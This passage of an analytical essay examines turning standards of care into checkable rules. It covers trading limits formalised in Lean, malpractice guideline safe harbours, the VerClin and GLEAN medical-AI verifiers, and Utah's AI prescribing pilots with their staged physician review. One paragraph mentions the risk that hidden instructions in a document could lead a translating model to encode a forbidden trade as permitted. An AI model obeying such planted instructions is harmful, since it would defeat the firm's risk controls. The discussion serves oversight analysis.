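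The SEC proposed the Market Access Rule in January 2010, and the first compliance date was in July 2011, more than a year before Knight's losses. Rashie is therefore mistaken in saying that the SEC introduced the rule after failures such as Knight's. Knight failed to follow a rule that was already in force, which suggests that writing a good rule is only part of the problem.

### Three orders of $4 million

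The paper's sample policy is "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital." If a firm has $50 million available, the limit is $5 million, so the system blocks an order for $5.2 million. Whether it also blocks a series of $4 million orders depends on how Aristotle translated the policy.

Let v be the value of the new order, C the capital at the start of the day and S the total value of the orders already sent that day. The policy could mean any of these:

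- **Each order separately:** v ≤ 0.1 × C
- **Each order, compared with the capital that remains:** v ≤ 0.1 × (C − S)
- **All the day's orders together:** S + v ≤ 0.1 × C

| Order | Each order separately | Compared with remaining capital | All orders together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $4 million | Passes | Passes (limit $5 million) | Passes |
| Second $4 million | Passes | Passes (limit $4.6 million) | Blocked |
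| Third $4 million | Passes | Passes (limit $4.2 million) | Blocked |
| Fourth $4 million | Passes | Blocked (limit $3.8 million) | Blocked |
| Total sent | $16 million | $12 million | $4 million |

The first two translations allow three orders totalling $12 million, or 24% of the firm's capital. The first would also let the agent spend $48 million in twelve orders.

A proof checker cannot detect this mistake. All three versions are valid Lean code, and the kernel would apply each one exactly as written. Aristotle's error-repair process does not help either, because it starts only when Lean finds an error.

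The agent can get past the limit without meaning to, unlike a customer who splits a bank deposit to evade one. Trading programs routinely divide large orders to avoid moving the price, and Knight's router was also built to divide orders.

The first version is probably the most literal reading of the English sentence. But the Market Access Rule requires thresholds "in the aggregate", so a broker that relied only on the first version would not comply. If a firm buys $4 million of a share and then tries to sell it, the third version counts $8 million and blocks the sale, even though the sale would leave the firm with little at risk. A better limit might measure how much the firm stands to lose at any moment, but that would need more data and a longer policy.

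The people who wrote the policy could settle the question if asked whether three orders of $4 million should pass. Testing a translation with examples like this takes little effort and would catch the error, but it works only for the cases somebody thinks of.

Rashie recognises that translation is the system's main weakness, but worries mostly about attackers. For example, hidden instructions in a document might make Aristotle treat a forbidden action as a permitted one, and the kernel would then approve it. Rashie suggests a fixed table linking each financial term to one Lean symbol. This could keep the meaning of "capital" consistent, but it would not by itself show whether a 10% limit applies to one order or a whole day.

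Rashie would also run the system in a sandbox, a sealed environment that stops bad code from reaching other computers. But a sandbox can't contain the damage from a bad trade the system approves, because approved trades are supposed to reach the market.

### Does a proof satisfy the rule?

Rashie goes too far in saying that the protocol "directly" satisfies the Market Access Rule. A broker must also show that its limits are appropriate, and Lean cannot check this. If Merrill had written its limit of 5 million shares in Lean, the kernel would have certified that the Qualys order was within the limit.

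Rashie also argues that a safeguard based on a language model would fail the rule's requirement that controls be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", because language models are never completely predictable. But that requirement concerns who operates the controls, because the SEC did not want brokers to leave them to their customers. An unpredictable filter might well fail the separate requirement that controls be "reasonably designed", but that standard does not require perfection.

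The control requirement could even be a problem for the protocol, because an outside company's model would write the code that enforces the broker's limits. FINRA has criticised brokers for using outside vendors' tools without investigating them properly or understanding how they work, so a broker using the protocol would need someone who can read Lean.

Blocking an order is not always safe, either. Suppose an agent buys $4 million of shares, then tries to place a second trade to protect the firm against a fall in their price. If a cumulative limit blocks the second trade, the firm bears more risk than if both trades or neither had gone through. Such a limit needs exceptions, as Lehman's rules of the road do. Checking one order at a time has the same weakness as the old lists of trust investments.

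### Advice in a client's interests

The Market Access Rule limits the damage a bad order can do to brokers and markets, but it does not require an investment to be right for the customer. Another SEC rule, Regulation Best Interest, has applied since 2020 when a broker recommends an investment to an ordinary individual.

Its care obligation requires brokers to use "reasonable diligence, care, and skill", which is very close to the language of negligence. A broker must understand the risks, rewards and costs of what it recommends. It must have a reasonable basis for believing that the recommendation is in this customer's "best interest", which the regulation does not define, and it may not put its own interests first. A series of recommendations must not be excessive taken together, even if each one seems sensible alone.

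A program can check some of this:

- The customer's file records their age, income, goals and how soon they will need the money.
- The customer does not qualify for a cheaper version of the same fund.
- The customer can withdraw the money by the date they expect to need it.
- Trading costs are below a chosen share of the account. If a $100,000 account pays $15,000 a year in costs, it has to earn 15% just to break even.

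An AI agent could run these checks every time, and they could catch many bad recommendations. But passing them all would not show that the advice was good. For example, a 68-year-old might be considering an annuity, which would pay her a guaranteed income for life but charge her heavily for withdrawing her savings in the first seven years. The AI agent can compare the charges and confirm that she has $60,000 elsewhere for emergencies.

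Whether the annuity is in her interest may depend on her health, whether her children are likely to need help, and how much she would worry if her savings were in shares. A careful adviser would ask about these things, and would ask a different customer different questions. A program can check that the agent asked every question on a list, but it can't check whether the list included the question that mattered for her.

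## Medicine: practice guidelines as a legal defence and as code

Professional societies and government bodies publish clinical practice guidelines, which give doctors thousands of recommendations about what to ask, which tests to order and which treatments to try. Experts write these guidelines, and they are usually much more specific than "take reasonable care". Legislators have therefore tried to make compliance with them a defence in court, and computer scientists have tried to turn them into programs.

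### Maine's legal shield

In an American malpractice trial, expert witnesses normally tell the jury what a competent doctor would have done, so a doctor cannot be sure of the standard in advance. Many doctors respond with defensive medicine, which means ordering unnecessary tests to protect themselves from lawsuits. In 1990 Maine's legislature set up a demonstration project to deal with both problems. GAO's *Medical Malpractice* (1993), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, explains how it worked:

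- Committees made up mostly of doctors chose or wrote 20 guidelines in anaesthesiology, emergency medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, and radiology.
- The state's licensing boards adopted the guidelines as regulations, which took effect as a defence in January 1992.
- A participating doctor who was sued could plead compliance with a guideline, without needing an expert witness to establish the standard of care.
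- A patient could not use a doctor's departure from a guideline as evidence of negligence unless the doctor had introduced the guideline first.

Doctors joined voluntarily, and the defence was available in a specialty only if at least half of its doctors signed up. Most did, including 111 of the 121 eligible emergency physicians, despite a letter from a leading malpractice insurer passing on its defence lawyers' doubts. One lawyer predicted "check-list litigation", in which a case would depend on whether the doctor had missed an item rather than on whether the care was acceptable in the circumstances.

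Some of the rules would be easy for a program to check. During anaesthesia, someone had to measure the patient's blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes. The obstetricians defined "failure to progress", a common reason for a caesarean, as no change in the cervix or the baby's position after at least two hours of active labour. They defined active labour partly by how far the cervix had opened, which had to be at least 3 cm for a first birth and 4 cm for later ones.

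The emergency physicians' rule on neck X-rays was aimed at defensive medicine. An accident victim did not need an X-ray if all four of these conditions held:

1. The patient did not complain of neck pain.
2. The neck was not tender to the touch.
3. There were no signs of injury to the spinal cord or nerve roots, such as weakness or numbness.
4. The patient could give a reliable history and respond properly to an examination.

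The last condition requires judgment. A broken leg, for example, might hurt so much that the patient does not notice a neck injury.

The rules on anaesthesia, emergency medicine and obstetrics also let doctors deviate in "extenuating circumstances" if they recorded the deviation in the patient's notes. This exception is useful because the drafters did not have to predict every good excuse. A program could check that a doctor had written an explanation, but not whether the explanation was good.

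GAO describes research on skull X-rays that illustrates the trade-off in such rules. Doctors could have avoided 435 of 1,500 X-rays by X-raying only patients with certain symptoms, but they would have missed one fracture. At $115 per X-ray, the amount Maine's committee expected to save on each neck X-ray, finding that fracture cost about $50,000. A legislature might sensibly decide that this was too much, but a safe harbour would also deny compensation to the patient whose fracture was missed. A representative of Maine's trial lawyers similarly objected that an injury might be compensable in New York but not in Maine.

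### A defence that hardly anyone used

Five years into the project, insurers had reported only one claim in which a doctor invoked a guideline, according to *Medical Malpractice* (Mello and Kachalia, 2016), a review for the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. By the time the project ended, no doctor had used the defence in court.

One reason was that the guidelines covered only an estimated 3–4% of medical practice in the state. The neck X-ray rule was especially unlikely to help a defendant, because no lawsuit in Maine had alleged harm from a missing neck X-ray. Hospitals X-rayed most accident victims automatically. The committee knew this but chose the rule in the hope of saving money.

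The project's effect on medical practice was also small. An evaluation compared obstetric care under the project with earlier care in Maine and with care in Vermont and New Hampshire. Caesarean rates fell among participating doctors, but they fell at least as much in the comparison groups. Participants did improve more in following the guideline on fetal distress and documented their compliance better. Only one in five doctors said the project had changed how they practised, and many said they were already following the guidelines.

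The rules also needed regular updating. Maine's obstetrics committee revised its guidelines within two years, but medical opinion kept changing. In 2014 the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists advised doctors to treat 6 cm of cervical dilation as the start of active labour. A doctor still using Maine's thresholds of 3 and 4 cm could have diagnosed failure to progress too early and performed an unnecessary caesarean.

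Other states had little more success. Only 20% of eligible obstetricians joined a Florida project on caesareans, and its evaluators knew of no case in which a participant had used the defence. Minnesota let its scheme lapse and now bars guidelines written by certain local review committees from malpractice trials. As of 2016, Kentucky had the only remaining safe harbour, which covered only the treatment of workplace injuries.

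### What a broader safe harbour would have changed

Maine's project was too small to show what a safe harbour with many more guidelines would do. In *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (2014), Allen Kachalia and colleagues reviewed 266 Oregon malpractice claims that had closed between 2002 and 2009 and asked what would have happened if following a guideline had protected the doctor. The outcome would have changed in the doctor's favour in only 1% of the claims.

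Mello and Kachalia instead describe a sample of 907 claims, of which a safe harbour would have changed less than 1%. The published percentages fit together if the researchers started with 907 claims and reviewed 266 of them in detail. Society of Hospital Medicine's *Medical Malpractice & Guideline Use* reports that reviewers could apply a guideline in only half the cases, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor* reports that 63.1% of the harm was avoidable where doctors had strayed from one. On that reading, the numbers are roughly:

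| Stage | Claims |
|---|---|
| Full sample | 907 |
| Reviewed in detail | 266 |
| A guideline applied | 135 |
| The doctor had not followed it | 65 |
| Following it might have prevented the harm | 41 |
| A safe harbour would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favour | 3 |

The effect was small mainly because no guideline applied to about 85% of the claims, even though the researchers counted every guideline in a large national database. It was also small because doctors who had followed a guideline usually won anyway. If patients had also been able to use the guidelines against doctors, about 1.6% of the unpaid claims might have succeeded.

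The 41 claims in which a guideline might have prevented the harm suggest that doctors could avoid some injuries by following guidelines more often. But the study could not show that legal protection would persuade them to do so, and Maine's experience suggests that the effect might be small. The study also covered only claims that patients had brought, so it could not measure whether a safe harbour would reduce unnecessary testing.

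Mello and Kachalia also mention the risk that medical societies will write less demanding guidelines if they know the guidelines will protect their members in court.

### One patient, five diseases

Even good guidelines can give bad results when a doctor follows several at once. Cynthia Boyd and colleagues demonstrated this in a well-known 2005 *JAMA* paper. They imagined a 79-year-old woman with osteoporosis, osteoarthritis, type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and worked out what treatment she would get if her doctor followed the guideline for each disease.

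She would have to take 12 medicines, costing $406 a month, and follow a complicated programme of diet, exercise and monitoring. Some of the recommendations could also work against each other. For example, anti-inflammatory painkillers for arthritis can raise blood pressure. Most of the guidelines that Boyd and colleagues examined did not explain how to adapt the advice for older patients with several diseases.

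This patient was hypothetical, but her combination of diseases is not unusual. Applying each guideline to her separately creates the same problem as the old lists of trust investments, which were applied to each purchase separately. A program that checked her prescriptions against each guideline in turn could approve all of them. To detect that the whole regimen was too much, it would need a rule about the combination, such as a maximum number of daily doses. It would also need a way to decide which treatment to drop.

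*Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial answer by distinguishing hard constraints, which an AI system must satisfy, from soft ones, which it may balance against other considerations. Applicable clinical practice requirements might be hard, while advice from an optional handbook would be soft. A system that treated most of the five guidelines as soft could prescribe fewer medicines, but somebody would still have to decide how much each benefit matters to this patient.

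### When the whole profession falls short

In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court made the best-known departure from judging doctors by their profession's customs.

Barbara Helling had been seeing two ophthalmologists for years about her contact lenses. By the time they measured her eye pressure, she was 32 and glaucoma had permanently damaged her vision. Experts for both sides agreed that ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 people of that age had the disease. The jury found for the doctors.

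The Washington Supreme Court reversed the verdict and held that the doctors were negligent as a matter of law. The test was simple, harmless and inexpensive, and it could have prevented serious loss of sight. The court quoted Hand's opinion in *The T.J. Hooper* to explain why the profession's custom was not decisive.

The court did not work through the Hand formula, under which the case looks closer than the opinion suggests. If a test costs $5, finding one case among 25,000 patients costs $125,000. That may well be worth paying to save someone's sight, but the full cost also includes follow-up visits for healthy people whose first test was abnormal. Like Holmes in *Goodman*, the judges turned the facts of one case into a general rule.

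In 1975 Washington's legislature responded with a statute that measured doctors against the skill, care and learning of others in their profession. Four years later, in *Gates v. Jensen*, the state's supreme court held that the statute had not overruled *Helling*. Courts elsewhere have rarely followed *Helling*.

### The 2024 restatement

In 2024 the members of the American Law Institute approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law. It keeps the profession's own standard, under which a doctor must provide the care "regarded as competent among similar medical providers in the same or similar circumstances". Hall (2025) explains in *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* that section 6(b) of the restatement lets a doctor use compliance with a relevant and authoritative guideline to rebut a claim of negligence. Such evidence can also be "sufficient to find"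 that the doctor met an acceptable standard of care.

Hall gives the example of a doctor who tells a woman at low risk of breast cancer that she does not need a mammogram every year. A federal task force recommends one every two years. Twenty months after her last mammogram, she turns out to have advanced cancer. She sues, and her expert testifies that annual testing is better.

Under the restatement, the doctor can rely on the task force's guideline and get the case to a jury without calling an expert on the standard of care, although an expert will usually have to explain why the guideline is authoritative or how it applies to the patient. The jury may still believe the patient's expert. The guideline therefore carries more weight than ordinary evidence but does not create a safe harbour or even a rebuttable presumption.

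Suppose instead that the patient has no expert witness and points out that the American Cancer Society recommends annual mammograms. This is not enough for her to win, because a doctor is negligent only if the care met none of the standards that competent doctors accept. Following an accepted guideline shows that the care met one of these standards, but care that departed from a guideline may still have met another. Guidelines also often describe ideal care rather than the minimum that the law requires.

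Breaking a rule usually hurts a defendant more than following it helps, but the restatement reverses this for medical guidelines. A hospital that recorded its doctors' compliance with authoritative guidelines would have useful evidence for its defence, and a recorded departure would not prove negligence on its own.

Hall is responding to Larry Stewart and Robert Peck, two prominent lawyers for injured patients, who argue that the provision is unfair to patients and lets the medical profession set its own standard. They also point out that many guidelines are of poor quality, contradict one another or reflect conflicts of interest. Hall replies that expert witnesses have the same faults, and that each side picks its own. A guideline based on published evidence and wide consultation may well be a better guide to professional opinion than one expert's experience.

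This reply is convincing for careful guidelines like the task force's, but much weaker for guidelines that a profession writes to protect itself, which is the kind of gaming Mello and Kachalia feared. Courts can still reject such guidelines. In *Adams v. Laboratory Corporation of America*, a court refused to rely on a professional group's guidelines because the group had moved from "disinterested scientific inquiry" into "litigation policy".

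The restatement is not binding, and its drafters acknowledge that this provision rests more on general principles than on extensive case law. If courts adopt the provision, it may reduce defensive medicine. Hall cites an account of a trial in which a jury rejected several national guidelines that recommended caution about a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors who hear of such verdicts have a reason to order the test despite the guidelines.

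### Turning guidelines into programs

In 1989 researchers started to develop Arden Syntax, a language for writing medical rules as code. Each rule handles a single decision. For example, if a laboratory reports low potassium in a patient who takes the heart drug digoxin, the program warns the doctor. These rules are simple to check, but each hospital has to adapt them because hospitals store their data in different ways.

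Asbru, a language from the late 1990s, can represent a whole course of treatment. It records what each step is meant to achieve, how long it should take, and when the doctor should start, suspend or abandon it. *Improving Medical Protocols by Formal Methods* (Annette ten Teije and colleagues, 2006) used Asbru to formalise published guidance on jaundice in newborn babies and on diabetes. Formalising the guidance exposed ambiguous terms, missing information and inconsistencies, much as work with Catala revealed a bug in the French benefits software.

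*The Evolving Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* quotes a guideline for ear, nose and throat surgeons that advises against ordering scans for patients who meet the criteria for acute sinusitis "unless a complication or alternative diagnosis is suspected". The rule and its exception clause are clear, but a program would still need a definition of what counts as a reason to suspect a complication or another diagnosis.

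### VerClin: guidelines as logical formulas

A newer system, VerClin, uses language models to handle such wording and applies the rules with ordinary logic. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how it prepares an answer to a medical question.

First, a language model reads each guideline and extracts its triggers, which are the conditions under which the guideline applies, and its exclusions, which are the conditions under which it does not. The system then turns each of these into a logical formula built from "all", "any" and "not". Every formula can take the form

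c = (p₁₁ and p₁₂ and …) or (p₂₁ and p₂₂ and …) or …

where each p is a single statement about the patient, such as "has neck pain". If a condition does not fit the system's medical vocabulary, VerClin keeps it as a sentence for a language model to interpret later.

A language model also converts the conversation with the patient into separate claims, and attaches to each the exact words that support it. VerClin then gives every statement in a formula one of four truth values:

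- **Entailed:** the evidence supports it.
- **Contradicted:** the evidence goes against it.
- **Both:** the evidence conflicts.
- **Unknown:** the evidence does not settle it.

"Not" swaps entailed and contradicted and leaves "both" and unknown unchanged. A list joined by "and" is entailed only if every item is entailed, and contradicted if any item is contradicted. Otherwise, the list is "both" if any item is "both", and unknown if none is. A list joined by "or" is entailed if any item is entailed, and contradicted only if every item is contradicted.

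Maine's neck X-ray rule shows why this is useful. Suppose the notes record no neck pain, no tenderness and a reliable patient, but not whether the doctor checked for numbness. A program that treats missing information as "no" would conclude that the patient does not need an X-ray. In VerClin's logic, the numbness condition is unknown, so the whole formula is unknown and the program cannot use the rule to skip the X-ray.

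Exclusions work differently. If the evidence supports an exclusion, it overrides any trigger, however strong. If the evidence about an exclusion conflicts, the guideline remains unresolved. But if the exclusion is unknown, the guideline still applies. The result can therefore depend on whether the drafter writes a condition as part of the trigger or as an exclusion. Suppose a rule allows doctors to skip the X-ray only if the patient has no other painful injury, and the patient meets the remaining conditions:

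| What the notes show about another painful injury | Trigger requires "no other painful injury" | Exclusion says "unless there is another painful injury" |
|---|---|---|
| There is none | Rule applies | Rule applies |
| There is one | Rule does not apply | Rule does not apply |
| The evidence conflicts | Rule does not apply | Unresolved |
| The notes do not mention it | Rule does not apply | Rule applies |

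The two versions mean the same thing in ordinary English, but only the second lets the doctor skip the X-ray when the notes are incomplete. Lawyers would recognise this as a burden-of-proof question. A drafter has to decide what should happen when nobody knows whether an exception applies, and for a dangerous injury the first version is safer.

VerClin tries to fill such gaps. When an unknown statement could change the result, it prompts a language model to judge the statement from the evidence in the case, then reruns the logic. If the model's answer lacks proper support, the statement stays unknown.

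Language models acting as medical specialists next check whether each matching guideline suits the patient, and the system keeps a guideline if at least one specialist approves it. It then gives each remaining guideline a total of 1 plus two scores, and lists the lowest totals first. The priority score runs from 0 for critical guidance to 3 for low-priority guidance. The trigger score is 0 for a strong trigger, 1 for a moderate one and 2 for a weak one. Critical guidance with a weak trigger therefore totals 3 and appears before low-priority guidance with a strong trigger, which totals 4.

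This ranking is meant for patients like Fan and colleagues' invented example, a 52-year-old man with chest tightness and a reassuring first heart test. He also has a sore calf and has just taken a 13-hour flight, which could point to a blood clot. The guidance about clots should appear near the top because missing one could kill him, even if a clot is unlikely.

Finally, the language model GPT-5.2 receives the guidelines and writes the answer. Its instructions are to include the accepted guidance, but no program checks whether it does. VerClin can show which guidelines matched and why, but it is not a runtime monitor, so the final advice may still omit or contradict them. If the patient has five diseases, GPT-5.2 also has to reconcile the guidelines, because the logic does not.

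### How much the logic helped

Fan and colleagues compared VerClin with GPT-5.2 alone and with retrieval, a simpler method that finds five relevant guidelines and gives GPT-5.2 their text. They used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with scoring criteria, and part of LLMEval-Med, another medical test.

| System | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional | LLMEval-Med (part) |
|---|---|---|---|
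| GPT-5.2, high reasoning setting | 40.35 | 46.92 | 85.31 |
| GPT-5.2 with retrieval | 45.71 | 69.89 | 90.52 |
| VerClin | 50.44 | 74.38 | 90.52 |

VerClin scored 4 to 5 points higher than retrieval on both HealthBench tests and tied with it on LLMEval-Med. On HealthBench Professional, just giving GPT-5.2 the guidelines raised its score by about 23 points, which was most of the improvement.

The formal logic also depended heavily on the language model's judgments about unknown statements. Without them, VerClin's score on HealthBench Professional fell to 65.56, below retrieval's, because the program could not tell whether a patient's description satisfied a condition and left too many guidelines unresolved. The logic is consistent, but someone or something must interpret the facts first.

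The scores probably overstate how well VerClin would do in a hospital. Its rules came from guidelines and scoring criteria supplied with the benchmarks, not from a hospital's own collection. Fan and colleagues excluded the test cases when they extracted rules from HealthBench, but they also corrected the system using its failures on the same benchmarks they used to score it. They acknowledge that the results measure performance after this fitting, not on unfamiliar material. They did not separately measure how often the language model mistranslated a guideline. The lack of such a measurement was also the main gap in the evidence for the Lean-Agent Protocol.

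### GLEAN: a probability instead of a match

*Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026) describes GLEAN, another system for checking medical AI. GLEAN uses guidelines to estimate the probability that an AI agent's diagnosis is correct, and does not try to prove that a guideline applies.

The agent works through a case in steps, such as taking a history, examining the patient and ordering a scan. At each step, a second language model judges whether what the agent did and found fits the guideline for its final diagnosis. GLEAN records how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no" as a number between 0 and 1. It converts these ratings into odds and combines them. In the simplest version, with ratings s₁, s₂ and so on, the total is

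S = log(s₁ / (1 − s₁)) + log(s₂ / (1 − s₂)) + …

If the ratings are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9, the odds are 4 to 1, 2 to 3 and 9 to 1, which multiply to 24 to 1, or a probability of 96%. The second step, rated 0.4, counts against the diagnosis but does not rule it out, whereas one contradicted condition in a VerClin trigger makes an entire "and" list fail.

Language models' ratings are often overconfident, so GLEAN uses past cases with known answers to learn how totals like this 96% relate to the real chance that a diagnosis is right. The full version also combines several guidelines and gives earlier steps less weight. If the result is still uncertain, GLEAN consults more guidelines and compares the diagnosis with the main alternatives.

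Zhang and colleagues tested GLEAN on hospital records of patients with three diseases. With the extra checks, a correct diagnosis received a higher score than a wrong one more than 94% of the time. When an agent made several attempts at each case and GLEAN picked the best, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 77.5%. Without the guidelines, the second model's ratings did not reliably separate right diagnoses from wrong ones.

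GLEAN estimates the probability that a diagnosis is correct, which gives negligence law the input to the Hand formula that people usually have to guess. Suppose a doctor's review costs $200 and would prevent $4,000 of harm if the diagnosis was wrong. The review is worth its cost whenever the chance of error is above 5%. A hospital could turn this into a checkable rule by requiring a review of every diagnosis that GLEAN rates as less than 95% likely to be correct.

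The hospital would still have to put a value on the harm and show that the probabilities were accurate for its own patients. GLEAN also measures whether a diagnosis is likely to be right, not whether the care was reasonable. A careful doctor can reach the wrong diagnosis when a disease looks like something else, and a careless one can guess correctly.

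## Prescribing by AI in Utah: permission with fixed limits

Some AI systems in Utah prescribe medicine, whereas VerClin and GLEAN only produce or check medical advice. One system, from the company Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. Another, from Nolla Health, has issued new prescriptions for acne since October 2026. Doctors review every prescription at first and progressively fewer later.

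The state allows this through a "regulatory mitigation agreement". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, negotiates each agreement with a company and the agency that regulates the activity, here the Division of Professional Licensing. The agency promises not to enforce certain rules, chiefly those against practising without a licence, for up to a year and only while the company keeps to the written limits.

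### What the systems may prescribe

Doctronic's limits are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026), which the parties had signed in October 2025 despite its title. A renewal goes like this:

1. The patient acknowledges a notice that they are dealing with an AI, and proves their identity through an outside service.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The program matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
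3. The program searches Surescripts, a network of prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a doctor takes over.
4. The AI confirms how the patient takes the drug and what it is for. It asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms, recent changes in health and laboratory tests.
5. The AI applies clinical guidelines and approves the renewal, refuses it or passes the case to a doctor.
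6. The pharmacy receives the renewal marked as AI-generated, and the pharmacist can refer it to a doctor.

Nolla's system has a harder task because it also makes the diagnosis. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the limits on Nolla's system and how the state has changed the limits on Doctronic's.

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted drugs | A list of 192, from which the state later removed two | Low-risk creams and gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid |
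| Forbidden | Controlled substances, new prescriptions, any change of treatment | Controlled substances, oral medicines, isotretinoin |
| Quantity | 30, 60 or 90 days, with a limited number of renewals between visits to a clinician | Not specified |
| Patients blocked or passed to a doctor | Those with a mismatched prescription, conflicting information, possible complications or a complex case | Those under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, with severe acne, or with known contraindications or organ impairment |
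| Requests for a doctor | Patient or pharmacist, at any point | Patient, at any hour and free of charge |

A program can easily check a drug against a list or a patient's age against 18. Other limits require someone to make a judgment first. Nolla's system must exclude acne that scores above 3.5 on a standard severity scale, which usually runs from 0 (clear) to 4 (severe). The cut-off is exact, but the AI still has to assess the patient's skin to get the score. Doctronic's system must call a doctor when a case exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", but the agreement does not define these thresholds or specify how many renewals are allowed between visits.

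Doctronic's pilot seems to include drugs that require regular laboratory monitoring, although Medical Economics (2026) reported that it excludes them. The pilot's drug list includes levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid, and spironolactone, for heart failure, and doctors routinely order blood tests for patients on either. The AI only asks whether the patient has had the appropriate tests.

The agreement also turns parts of Utah's telehealth law into procedures. The law requires providers to document a patient's history and symptoms, and to be able to make appropriate referrals "when medically indicated". The state treats Doctronic's AI as meeting the first requirement if it follows the steps above, and the second if it follows the rules for calling a doctor. Following the procedure therefore satisfies the regulator, even when a good doctor would have done more.

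### A patient who passes every check

Suppose a 76-year-old widow asks Doctronic to renew her amlodipine, a drug for high blood pressure. Her identity, bottle and prescription record match. She takes no other drugs, has no allergies and is up to date with her tests. She says her blood pressure was normal in the spring, so the tablets are working, and that she has had no dizziness or other side effects. The AI approves another 90 days.

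But she has eaten very little since her husband died in June and has lost ten kilograms. Her blood pressure has fallen too, and the old dose is now too strong. Last week she fell getting out of bed. She blames the rug, so she doesn't mention the fall. A careful doctor who saw her would notice her loose clothes and the bruise on her arm, and measure her blood pressure sitting and standing.

The state could add questions about weight and falls, which would probably catch this patient. Replacing the examination would be harder, because the AI has only the records and what she thinks is worth telling it.

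However, a human doctor might also have missed the problem. Doctronic notes in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. In those cases, the AI asks the patient more questions than the doctor would have. Since courts mostly judge doctors by the standards of their profession, a doctor who renewed her tablets without contacting her might not have been negligent.

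The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects to treating renewals as low-risk paperwork, arguing that they often require individual judgment about whether a patient's condition has changed, tests are overdue or side effects have appeared. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to the patient's existing health record. It weighed the advantages against how much information doctors normally have when they renew a prescription. A record would help identify overdue tests, but it would not show the widow's weight loss unless somebody had weighed her since June.

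### What staged review can detect

As Bruce reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), Nolla's service, which starts at $4.99 a month, has three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription before it goes out for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

The state's FAQ describes stricter stages. At first, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. The company can apply to move to the next stage only after "hundreds of cases" in which the AI and the physicians agreed at least 95% of the time and the AI missed no hard stop, a condition that should have blocked the prescription. In the last stage, physicians audit at least 10% of prescriptions each month. The signed agreement would show which account is right.

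The difference matters because 100 patients are too few to reveal an uncommon danger. If 1 prescription in 200 is unsafe, the chance that 100 prescriptions include no unsafe one is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. The same calculation for other numbers, at one prescription per patient, gives:

| Prescriptions reviewed | Chance that none is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage, in Bruce's account) | 61% |
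| 250 (Doctronic's first stage, as signed) | 29% |
| 500 (Nolla's first two stages) | 8% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's first two stages) | 0.2% |

If 1 in 200 prescriptions is unsafe, it takes about 600 to have a 95% chance of including an unsafe one. Even if the first 100 are all safe, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. The later stages detect more unsafe prescriptions, but only after patients have the medicine. At a rate of 1 in 200, about two of the 400 patients in Nolla's second stage would receive an unsafe prescription before a physician looked at it.

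Sampling protects individual patients even less. If the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month, about five are unsafe, and a 10% audit again has roughly a 60% chance of missing all of them. Over a year, the audits would include about six of the 60 unsafe prescriptions. That should be enough to reveal a problem, but nobody would check the other 54 unless a patient complained or came to harm. According to the state, a severe adverse event returns the whole system to full physician review.

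These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every unsafe prescription. A physician who read the widow's answers would probably approve the renewal too.

Agreement rates can also be misleading. If an AI approves every request and doctors reject only the 1 in 200 that is unsafe, they agree 99.5% of the time. That is well above Nolla's 95%. It would also pass Legion Health's stricter pilot for psychiatric renewals, which requires more than 98% agreement over 250 requests and then more than 99% over the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. The rule about hard stops is more useful because a single miss counts, but it covers only the dangers on the list. Doctronic's agreement commits the company to measuring how often doctors and the AI agree but sets no pass mark.

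The state has tightened one of Doctronic's conditions. Originally, the system could advance after 250 cases in total, an average of fewer than two per drug on the list. Now each group of medicines needs 250 cases, and the office must still approve the move.

### Results so far

Doctronic's main evidence before the launch was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote the study, and urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions for chronic conditions. TechRepublic reports that an analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* found the state's guardrails meaningful but the evidence before launch limited, and recommended independent evaluation.

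About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements between its AI and the doctors as worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought harm to typical users was unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

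Doctors were still approving every renewal at that point, so the clean record shows that the AI and the doctors were safe together, but it is little evidence that the AI would be safe working alone.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office about Doctronic. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, which strongly recommended suspending the pilot. They worried that the AI would authorise renewals without the necessary clinical oversight, and that financial motives might override the duty to patients.

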